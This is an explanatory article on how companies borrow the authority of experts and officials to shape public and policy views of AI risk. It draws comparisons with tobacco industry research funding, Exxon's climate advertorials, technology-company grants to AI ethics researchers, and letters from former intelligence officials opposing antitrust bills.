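# How commercial interests use experts and officials to shape the public view of AI risk

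## What is borrowed authority, and who profits from how AI risk is described?

A firm borrows authority when it uses a statement by a more trusted person or body to make a claim that serves the firm. Suppose a company that makes AI chips wants Congress to drop a bill requiring safety tests for very large AI models. The company buys a full-page ad in a newspaper that lawmakers read. Most of the page is a photograph of a retired general, with a sentence from a speech the general gave the year before: "The country that hesitates on AI will lose the next war." The company's name is at the bottom in small type.

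The example is invented, but real cases have the same links: a speaker (the general), a statement (the sentence), a firm with money at stake (the chip maker), a channel (the newspaper page) and an audience (whoever reads it). Something can go wrong at each link. The general may sit on the chip maker's board, the speech may have gone on to ask for stricter testing, or readers may miss the small type. Even if nothing goes wrong, and the general has thought hard about the matter and is right, the page is still borrowed authority, because the term describes how a claim is spread, whether or not it is true. Buying the page is also amplification, which means spreading someone else's statement further than it would otherwise have gone.

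A good deal depends on what ties the general to the company. The general may be paid, allied or merely quoted.

A paid speaker works for the firm or takes its money. John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton, two critics of the public relations industry, describe a 1997 case in an extract from their book *Trust Us, We're Experts*, printed in Metro Times. Georgetown University's Credit Research Center published a study that concluded many debtors used bankruptcy to evade their debts. Lloyd Bentsen, a former US Treasury secretary, cited it in a newspaper column supporting tighter bankruptcy law. He did not mention that the credit industry funded the whole center, that Visa and MasterCard had put $100,000 into the study, or that the industry had hired him as a lobbyist. Tobacco companies' payments to scientists are another example. Such payments create a conflict of interest, which is a tie, usually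 financial, that gives a speaker a reason other than the evidence to favour one conclusion. Readers who learn of the payment at least know what to discount.

An allied speaker already agrees with the firm. The trade publication PR News describes "third party outreach", in which a campaigner looks for groups outside the client's industry that share the client's position and asks them to take the message to lawmakers. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar practice, described by a former congressional staffer in one of 17 interviews on AI policy. The staffer said companies can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs" and have no need to change anyone's mind. They can do this with seats on advisory boards, endowed professorships or money that frees an academic from teaching. The academics who agree with the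 industry then end up with more time and a bigger platform than those who don't.

Some speakers are quoted in a firm's advertisement without having any tie to the firm, and may not know the advertisement exists. This is very probably the most common relationship because it is the cheapest. The firm needs no contract and often no consent, and it has more public statements to choose from every day. It is also the hardest relationship to judge. Suppose 100 retired generals have spoken publicly about AI, and 20 of them think moving too slowly is the main danger. A chip maker can quote a different one of those 20 each week for months, and readers will conclude that the military agrees. All the generals quoted are independent and sincere, so investigating their finances would reveal nothing. The bias comes from how the company selects them. It could have run the same advertisements if 90 of the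 100 had held that view, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about how many generals do.

### Why outsiders persuade better than sellers

Firms borrow the authority of experts and officials because people discount what a seller says about its own product. Psychologists call an audience's trust in a speaker source credibility. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes the classic experiment. Yale students read articles on four disputed topics, each attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, the same article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The articles produced a net shift towards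 the position they argued in 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. For the submarine article, the figures were 36% and zero. The students learned the facts about equally well either way.

Four weeks later the gap had nearly closed. The net shift had fallen to about 12% for the trusted names and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer spontaneously connected them with their source. They also point out that the experiment had no neutral author for comparison, so the earlier gap may have arisen because distrust made the arguments less persuasive, not because trust made them more so. If so, the chip maker gains less from the general's reputation than from keeping readers from connecting the argument with the company. The main analysis covers only 61 students, all of them a captive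 audience.

Later research mostly agrees. A review of five decades of studies, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), found that credible sources generally persuade better but can be a liability in some conditions. Howes (2010) tested whether business news is more credible when it seems to come from a third party and found limited support, since only a press release on the company's own website was significantly less credible than the other channels. *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?* (2025) examines whether credibility still makes sources persuasive now that science is polarized and experts have lost authority.

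Public relations practitioners had a working version of borrowed authority long before psychologists did. *Abuse and self‐abuse*, a history of the trade, traces it to the first newspapers, whose advertisers noticed that an apparently independent report carried their message more cheaply than a paid notice, and arguably more credibly. Practitioners now call this the third-party technique. Merrill Rose, an executive at the PR firm Porter/Novelli, summed it up as "Put your words in someone else's mouth", a line that Stauber and Rampton quote in Metro Times. They also report a survey in which 89% of respondents found independent experts at least somewhat believable during a corporate crisis. Porter/Novelli, which sells the technique, commissioned that survey. According to Powerbase's *Third Party Technique*, the method depends on the public's belief that the speakers are reliable and serve the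 public interest. PR News' *Third-Party Endorsements Help Drive Successful Campaigns* gives practitioners much the same advice. Borrowed authority is the broader term because it also covers speakers, such as a general, whom the company never contacted.

### Framing, agenda-setting and capture

The sentence helps the chip maker mainly by presenting AI as a race between countries, in which the remedy is speed. This is framing, which means selecting some features of an issue so that one account of the problem and one remedy seem natural. A general who spoke instead of targeting software that misidentifies ambulances would be talking about the same technology, but testing would seem like the natural remedy.

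Agenda-setting is influence over which problems the public and lawmakers attend to, rather than over what they decide. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held, more than any other channel of industry influence. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, and running workshops on which harms deserve attention. One AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images meant that policing, military and surveillance uses were ignored. The interviews took place in early 2024, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' own account of these workshops is missing.

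Critics fear that this ends in regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, also describe "narrative capture", in which industry controls the story told about regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than regulators do. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise look for it elsewhere, and most of the people who have it work for those firms.

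Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a company that persuades a ministry to drop an unworkable rule has not captured it. Most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from the scholar Daniel Carpenter that a rule which suits one group does not by itself establish capture. The study covers 2,664 public comments on AI sent to US federal agencies. If firms were capturing agencies by overwhelming them with technical material, business comments should contain the most citations. Business comments in fact contained less evidence than other comments of the same length.

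### Who gains from which account

Two narratives about AI risk compete for public belief. In the risk-dismissive narrative, AI's dangers are small, distant or outweighed by its benefits, and rules are the main threat. In the risk-alarmed narrative, the dangers are grave and call for urgent action, rules or purchases. Someone can profit from either. The table covers AI developers (companies that build and sell AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta), their investors, the chip makers that supply them, and three kinds of safety vendor (companies that sell protection from AI's harms).

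| Who | Possible gain from a risk-dismissive narrative | Possible gain from a risk-alarmed narrative |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Fewer duties and delays; calmer customers | A name for powerful products; rules that large firms can afford and small rivals cannot |
| Investors in AI | Faster growth for the start-ups they own | Higher valuations for a technology that looks world-changing |
| Chip makers | More models trained, in more countries | Government orders, if the feared danger is a rival state's AI |
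| Safety vendors: security tools, deepfake detection | Indirect: wider use of AI leaves more to protect | Urgent demand for the product |
| Safety vendors: testing and audits | Small: a clean report can help a client argue against rules | Laws that oblige developers to hire them |
| Safety vendors: insurance | More firms willing to adopt AI and insure it | Demand for cover, and a reason for higher premiums |

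These entries are deduced from how each business earns its money, so they show only a motive. For some, there is evidence of a concrete stake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a long essay against AI fears and AI rules in June 2023, and TIME noted that his fund had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. The chiefs of Nvidia and Microsoft signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, a newsletter that supported the letter, offers one commentator's interpretation, linking the letter to a familiar business strategy called commoditizing the complement, in which cheap and plentiful models leave customers more to spend on the chips that run them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that would like private bodies such as insurers to do much of the work of regulators, reports that insurers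 have begun to offer or develop products for AI risks.

The table leaves out many established interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, schools and universities, health care, financial services and media companies among those that AI threatens. They too may want rules to protect their income.

A single firm can benefit from presenting its product as immensely powerful and new rules as harmful. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeals to customers by calling AI quite possibly the most important thing our civilization has created, and later reassures regulators that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. A developer can also use the danger itself as an argument for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds this in statements by Anthropic's leadership, which warned of risks to national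 security within two to three years and argued that a pause in US development would hand power to adversaries. These positions are consistent, since a person can believe that a technology is dangerous and that a particular pause would make things worse. Still, Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Some sceptics suspect that the warnings themselves are "a kind of backdoor marketing tactic", in the words of the *New York Times* writer Kevin Roose, quoted in the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023).

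### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known theory of how sincere alarm and private profit combine came from a puzzled civil servant. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, recalled reviewing costly federal regulations in the 1970s. Yandle had expected businesses to welcome the help, and found that some of their representatives were afraid the review would succeed. What industry wants from regulators, Yandle concluded, is protection from competition, from technological change and from losses, and a well-built rule can provide it while looking like public service. The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. With the details that Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, added in 1999, the theory goes like this:

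1. The public worries about something, in this case drink.
2. Baptists campaign to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and so give legislators a respectable reason to vote for the law.
3. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. They stay out of sight and spend part of the expected profit on politicians.
4. Legislators gain a moral cause and a source of funds, and regulators get a rule that is easy to administer.
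5. Once the law is in force, the Baptists watch for violations, which protects the bootleggers' market at no cost to the bootleggers.

The two groups don't need to meet. Their interests diverge on the details of a rule, and the theory's most useful prediction is that the bootleggers' influence will show there. Bootleggers want less competition but the same demand, so they would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. Signs of their influence include stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for companies already in the market, and rules that prescribe a particular technology when they could have prescribed a result. Yandle's prime example is the 1977 US clean air law, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did the producers of dirty coal. The theory also predicts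 that such rules last because both groups defend them, and that reform has to wait for a shock, such as a new technology that makes the protection worthless.

In the AI version of the theory, safety advocates are the Baptists and established developers are the bootleggers. The R Street Institute makes this argument but grants that many of the advocates are sincere. Andreessen is harsher. He predicts a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and counts researchers who receive salaries or grants to study AI's dangers as probable bootleggers too. He also has a financial interest in making this accusation, because his fund holds dozens of start-ups and would lose from such a cartel.

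The evidence for this version is weaker than its popularity suggests. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors. One of the three, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The theory can also explain weak rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) extends it to deregulation and finds that which moral arguments win depends on the administration in power. A firm that wants no rules also needs someone to make a moral case for its position, such as a retired general who worries about losing a war.

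One weakness of the theory is that it fits too many cases. Almost any rule or repeal benefits somebody, and Yandle remarks that once one knows the pattern, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". Finding a firm that gains from a rule is therefore poor evidence that the firm brought it about.

The theory also can't show whether the Baptists are right. Andreessen concedes that they sometimes are, and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. In one of Yandle's own cases, courts and regulators in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. Whether the owl needed the forest is a question for biologists and can't be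 settled by looking at Weyerhaeuser's profits.

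## How did tobacco and oil companies use scientists, and do AI firms do the same?

Weyerhaeuser profited from biologists' conclusions about owls without having to hire any biologists. In 1953, by contrast, scientists were reaching conclusions that could ruin the American cigarette companies, so the companies found, funded and publicised other scientists. Oil companies later did some of the same things over climate change. Critics now accuse AI companies of copying both industries. The critics have a good case about university funding, but a much weaker one when they suggest that AI companies are hiding a danger they privately know to be real.

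### Cigarettes

By 1950 lung cancer was killing more American men than cancer of the prostate, colon or stomach. Americans' cigarette consumption had risen from about 49 per person a year in 1900 to more than 3,000, and a growing number of doctors suspected a connection. In December 1953 the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder reported that mice developed tumours after he painted tar from cigarette smoke on their backs. In *Written Direct*, his sworn testimony for the US government's lawsuit against the cigarette companies, the historian Allan Brandt dates a scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer to the mid-1950s.

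That same month, the chief executives of all but one of the major cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on the 15th, according to PBS's *A Council of War* (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* gives the 14th). The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped the executives plan a response. Its staff wrote in a memo that the executives wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", and in another memo nine days later called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

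On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954*, an archive sheet that reprints the text, puts the audience at an estimated 43 million Americans. Under the new joint name Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954), the companies promised to pay for research into tobacco and health. A "scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run it, advised by a board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business. The companies were using the standing of experts they had not yet appointed and the promise of research nobody had done, whereas borrowed authority usually starts with an expert who has already said something useful.

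The committee was much less independent than the advertisement had suggested. Hill & Knowlton executives and industry scientists chose the scientific director. The executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background, and the first chairman was the retired head of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. A group of industry lawyers monitored the work with liability suits in mind. Many researchers had urged the companies to give the money to an outside body such as the American Cancer Society, arguing that the public would believe only an independent assessment. Brandt concludes that the scientific programme always came second to public relations.

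The grants did pay for a considerable amount of good science. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how tobacco and technology companies fund universities. It reports that the people in charge of the committee's money, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred basic research on cancer and studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. By 1986 the committee, now called the Council for Tobacco Research, could announce that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. In 1990 the jury in a Mississippi liability trial saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received its grants. A biologist who had never written about smoking could therefore still help the companies in court.

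The companies also needed people to dispute the evidence, and at first they didn't have to pay anyone to do it. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, suspected that some inherited trait made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Joseph Berkson, the head of statistics at the Mayo Clinic, distrusted studies of hospital patients and thought it odd that smoking seemed to cause so many diseases. These were fair questions early on. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered Fisher's by showing that a hidden factor could explain the figures only if it were at least as strongly linked to lung cancer as smoking was. Nobody had found or even suggested such a factor.

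The industry kept broadcasting Fisher's and Berkson's objections anyway. When new findings appeared, the research committee gave reporters a statement that there was "nothing new" in them. Both men eventually became paid consultants to the industry. In the terms used earlier for the retired general, they started as allied speakers and ended as paid ones. They held their opinions before the consultancy, so the money can't explain why they first held them.

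The companies' choice of experts was deceptive as well as lopsided, because their own scientists had found evidence linking smoking to cancer. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a researcher at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the clinical data and wrote that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three years later a colleague, Alan Rodgman, isolated a potent carcinogen from the smoke of Camel cigarettes. Brandt was a witness for the side suing the companies, but he was quoting R.J. Reynolds's own papers, which anyone can look up. Lawsuits have put more than 40 million pages of tobacco documents online.

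From the 1970s, when researchers began to ask whether other people's smoke was harmful too, the industry did it all again with more attention to appearances. Philip Morris planned regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers, according to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of the company's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes how one such programme worked between 1989 and 1999:

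1. The companies recruited researchers in Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines. One of the Filipinos was a director in the Ministry of Health.
2. A Washington law firm, Covington & Burling, paid their fees.
3. The companies encouraged the consultants to seek research assignments from government bodies, which made them more credible.
4. The companies then amplified the consultants' views through media tours, newspaper columns and conferences.

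In the United States, Philip Morris had a strategy it called "sand in the gears". Landman and Glantz (2009) say this strategy, with help from Congressman Bliley, delayed the Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined whether the conclusions of 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 were related to their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews (13%) by other authors. After controlling for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero estimated that the odds of a no-harm conclusion were about 88 times higher for authors with industry ties.

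The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this odds ratio as "88 times more likely", which is a common mistake. Odds compare the number of reviews that found no harm with the number that found some, which was 29 to 2 for industry-affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others. The shares that found no harm, 94% and 13%, differ by a factor of about seven. The odds ratio is also very imprecise, because only two reviews by industry-affiliated authors found harm. Its true value could plausibly be as low as 16.

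A factor of seven is still very large, and three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them. But the study can't show whether the money changed the reviewers' views or went to people who already held them. The effect on a legislator reading the reviews to learn about passive smoking would have been the same either way.

A 1998 settlement ordered the Council for Tobacco Research and two sister bodies to dissolve. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a 2006 verdict banned US tobacco companies from re-forming them.

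### Climate change

Unlike R.J. Reynolds's scientists, Exxon's published good research on the danger of their employer's product. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared that research with what the company told the public. They read 187 documents: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written like opinion pieces. They recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people. Many took no position. Among those that did, 83% of the peer-reviewed publications (39 of 47) and 80% of the internal documents (16 of 20) acknowledged it. Only 12% of the advertorials (3 of 26) did, and 81% (21 of 26) expressed doubt.

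The 80% figure for internal documents depends on counting early doubt as reasonable. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that people were the cause until 1995, because the UN's climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years. Nearly all the internal documents are older than that. Without this allowance, 11 of the 18 that took a position both acknowledged climate change and doubted it. Exxon's scientists thought that warming was likely but that its size and timing were uncertain, much as other climate scientists did, so the 80% doesn't mean that Exxon was sure in 1980. The advertorials mentioned only the uncertainty, not the scientists' view that warming was likely.

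ExxonMobil objected that the 2017 study blurred together Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged in 1999. Supran and Oreskes replied in a 2020 addendum with a larger collection. Of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 51% of the 61 that did so across all years. They also found that Mobil had done mainstream climate research while running advertisements against that science, and that the merged company continued to express doubt. The shares expressing doubt are lower than in the 2017 study, but the advertorials still contrast with the scientific papers.

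Two of the advertorials relied directly on a scientist's authority. One from 2000, "Unsettled Science", used a graph from an article by Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who had reconstructed past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Keigwin called this "very misleading", saying no responsible scientist would draw conclusions about the whole planet from one part of the Atlantic. The other, from 2003, carried Stanford professor Lynn Orr's signature and the university's seal. Orr directed a research alliance at Stanford that Exxon funded, but his text correctly acknowledged that people were changing the atmosphere.

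Companies can also pay other organisations to make the argument. The Yale sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts that 164 organisations sceptical of climate change had produced between 1993 and 2013. Farrell mapped the 4,556 people connected with those organisations and used software to sort the texts by topic. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to write polarising texts than those without, and they wrote about different topics. As with the passive-smoking reviews, the donors may have shaped the texts or may have picked organisations that already wrote that way. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* tried to link particular funders to particular claims, but gaps in the funding records left it with 14 observations, too few to settle much.

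The best-known declaration by climate sceptics is the Oregon Petition, which a small private institute began circulating in 1998. More than 31,000 Americans signed its statement that there was no convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter. The organisers enclosed an article that looked so much like one from the Academy's journal that the Academy publicly disowned it. Seitz had also overseen research grants for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which was partly funded by oil and gas companies, according to *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*.

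Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign. More than ten million Americans have one, so about 0.3% of those eligible signed. The organisers did on a large scale what the chip maker did with its 20 generals. This does not mean the signatories were insincere. Claire Parkinson, a NASA climatologist, complained in the same article that people assume scientists who go against the mainstream have been "bought off by the oil industry", which she said is "not always true".

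### AI companies and universities

Abdalla and Abdalla named their Grey Hoodie Project after Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for mentions of funding from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

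Abdalla and Abdalla's most quoted finding is that 58% of AI ethics faculty have had such money, meaning a grant or award from one of the 14 companies at any point in their careers. The faculty counted had each published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The 58% is 19 of the 33 whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, and it excludes another 16 who had published too little about their funding to classify. If none of those 16 had taken company money, the share would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. A professor who won one small award fifteen years earlier counts the same as one whose whole laboratory is funded by Google. If former jobs and student fellowships count too, the figure rises to 32 of 33.

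The 58% of ethicists who had received company money matches the share among everyone who worked on AI at the four universities (48 of the 83 with known funding), so it doesn't suggest that companies single out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla stress that it is higher than the 52% for all computer scientists there, but ethicists of AI mostly work on AI, so AI researchers are the closer comparison. The simplest explanation is that technology companies pay for a great deal of AI research and fund ethics research at about the same rate. This may be worrying enough, but it differs from the tobacco case, where the companies chose projects for their bearing on a particular danger.

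The sample is small, comes from rich universities and stops in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at position papers on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 10 of 17 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at one of the companies. The exception was a workshop on finance, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks.

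Abdalla and Abdalla write that they cannot prove the companies intend to distort research, since no lawsuit has opened the companies' files, but that their argument doesn't depend on intent. A professor who depends on grants will tend to propose work that funders like, and funders will tend to like work that shares their view of the problem. Abdalla and Abdalla think this helps explain why so much research on fairness treats it as a mathematical problem with a technical solution. They also point out that Google used the same reasoning when it dismissed a campaign group's research critical of the company on the ground that Oracle, a rival, was one of the group's funders.

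Companies can tilt a field's published findings by funding researchers whose methods already tend to produce favorable results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose 100 researchers study whether chatbots harm teenagers, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use methods that usually find harm, and half use methods that usually don't. If a company gives grants that let 20 researchers in the second group publish twice as much, the yearly output goes from 50 papers on each side to 50 against 70, even though nobody has changed an opinion or distorted a result. The grant holders' longer publication lists then help them get senior posts, from which they edit journals and train the next generation. Something like this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies funded only the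 scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and those scientists often became prominent in the field.

Readers could allow for this if they knew which researchers had taken money and from whom. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people named on Meta's research blog as recipients of funding or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge the company as a funder. The comparison is rough, because it compares people with papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. It is more telling that several authors disclosed money from a company and declared no competing interests in the same paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this happened because researchers in the field don't regard such ties as important, not because these authors were hiding anything.

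Companies can also influence results through how they design a study. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook was good for people's well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. When Meta and outside academics studied possible harm to the 2020 US election, they used much stricter criteria. They found that people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less, and judged the difference not significant, though it would have passed the test used for well-being. The stricter test is better practice for a study that checks many outcomes, so each choice is defensible on its own. It later emerged that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the study was running. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures the pollution.

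Most of their evidence, like this example, concerns social media. The cases involving AI itself are fewer and more scattered. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after Gebru refused to retract work on the problems of large language models; Google said Gebru had resigned. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain topics. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt, then an executive at Google, once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it, much as Lloyd Bentsen did for the credit industry. These acts are all discreditable if true, but they don't show an organized effort like the Council for Tobacco Research.

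### How far the comparison goes

Historians can read the tobacco companies' internal correspondence, but outsiders have seen AI companies' only through occasional leaks. This matters most for the gravest accusation, that a company knew one thing and said another. Brandt could make it against tobacco companies only because Teague's and Rodgman's reports became public, and Supran and Oreskes had Exxon's memos. No comparable collection exists for any AI developer, so anyone who says that these companies privately know their products are catastrophically dangerous, or privately know that they are safe, is guessing.

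The tobacco archive took a long time to open, however. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a paper on the lessons of tobacco, dates the first research based on internal industry documents to 1995, more than forty years after the meeting at the Plaza. Before then, many people in public health treated the companies as partners. Critics of tobacco in 1985 had a list of grants and a few stray documents, roughly what critics of AI have today. The tobacco critics were right, but an honest industry could have left the same evidence, so the tobacco precedent is a reason to want internal documents from AI firms but can't replace them. Such documents aren't needed for the argument about industrial selection, which involves no claim about motives, or for the finding on disclosure, which rests on published papers.

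A second difference is that by the late 1950s the tobacco industry's experts were wrong and other scientists could show it. The 94% in Barnes and Bero's study is damning because passive smoking does cause disease. A similar study of AI might find that researchers with company money were far more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe, but it couldn't show whether they were mistaken, because the catastrophe is a forecast and well-informed people disagree about it. A company that promotes an optimistic professor today may be taking a side in an open dispute, as Exxon was in 1982 when its staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming. Supran and Oreskes could separate reasonable from unreasonable doubt about warming only because they had dates from a UN panel to judge it against.

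The second difference doesn't apply to every claim the companies make. Researchers can measure some of the effects AI is having now, such as whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The comparison with tobacco is much closer on these questions. Even without knowing who is right about the future, researchers can also check whether a company tells investors, regulators and customers the same thing.

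AI developers seem to differ most from tobacco companies in how they publicize danger. No cigarette company ever advertised that its product might kill everyone, but the leaders of several AI developers have said something close to that in public. On the tobacco model, industry money should go to research that finds no harm. This prediction fails for developers that fund research on catastrophic risk and publish alarming results, even if the alarm is a way of selling their products, as some suspect. A weaker prediction is that a company will favour research that fits its own account of the problem and points to a remedy it can accept. That is harder to test, since almost any grant can be made to fit it. A developer that is open about one danger may also not be open about others. It can warn of rogue AI in the 2030s without disclosing how its chatbot affects teenagers now.

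Abdalla and Abdalla concede that their analogy is "both polarizing and imperfect", and they chose it partly to provoke a reaction. When they showed early drafts to colleagues, many could not see how funding would sway research and assumed that peer review would catch any problem. But peer review at biomedical journals did not stop tobacco money from influencing research. They also grant that most people think technology companies, unlike cigarette makers, have done more good than harm, so universities have more to lose by refusing the technology companies' money.

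AI researchers are worse off in one respect than the scientists who studied smoking. For his experiments on mice, Wynder could buy cigarettes from any tobacconist. AI researchers can freely download and test open-weight models, but they need the company's permission to see records of what hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot and what they do next. Even with permission, they may get the data late or incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that academics who joined Facebook's data-sharing programme waited almost two years for the data, and discovered only after publishing several papers that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing.

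## How do firms use experts and officials to play AI risk down?

In Washington, some of technology companies' most useful advocates are former heads of intelligence agencies. They argue that falling behind China would be worse than the risks of AI, though few of them say AI is harmless. This is still a risk-dismissive narrative because it presents rules as the main threat. Technology companies used the same argument against antitrust bills before anyone used it against AI rules.

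### Retired security officials and the race with China

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six bills to curb the power of companies such as Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. On 15 September twelve former national security officials wrote to House leaders asking them to wait until Congress had studied the bills' effect on national security. The signatories included Leon Panetta, who had run both the Pentagon and the CIA, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. According to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021), they argued that breaking up American companies while leaving Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent alone could hold back the innovation that keeps America ahead.

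Axios also reported that several of the twelve had joined the boards of organisations that take money from firms like Google and Amazon, or work for them. The Daily Caller News Foundation, crediting *Politico*, reported that all twelve had financial ties to big technology companies. Some of these ties were remote. According to The Western Journal's *Internet Watchdog Says Ex-Intelligence Community Officials Are Echoing Big Tech Talking Points*, Coats advised the law firm King & Spalding, which had represented Google before the House antitrust subcommittee. A large law firm has many clients, so this tie is weak evidence that Google influenced Coats's decision to sign. Two other signatories, Michael Morell and Frances Townsend, had more direct ties. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported that by April 2022 both sat on the security board of the American Edge Project, a campaign group that Facebook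 funded.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, promoted the letter the same day on its blog, in Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021). TechNet, another trade group, later quoted the letter at length to support a senator who had security worries about one of the bills. In April 2022 Clapper, Harman and colleagues (2022) signed a second letter, asking Congress to also send the bills to the armed services, intelligence and homeland security committees of both chambers, which would have delayed them considerably. Panetta, Morell and Townsend signed both letters.

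The 2021 letter depended partly on the economic claim that restraining a few very large companies would slow American innovation. Its twelve signers had no special authority on that question, although a former head of the CIA knows far more than most people about what the Chinese government wants. Representative David Cicilline, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that the evidence was "just the opposite", because competition drives innovation. Five advocacy groups led by the American Economic Liberties Project (2021) added that monopolies serve their shareholders first, that Apple and Google had courted Beijing, and that a few giant companies make easy targets for hackers. The groups' case was also uneven, since they blamed the rise of TikTok on Facebook for killing Vine, a video app that Twitter had owned and closed.

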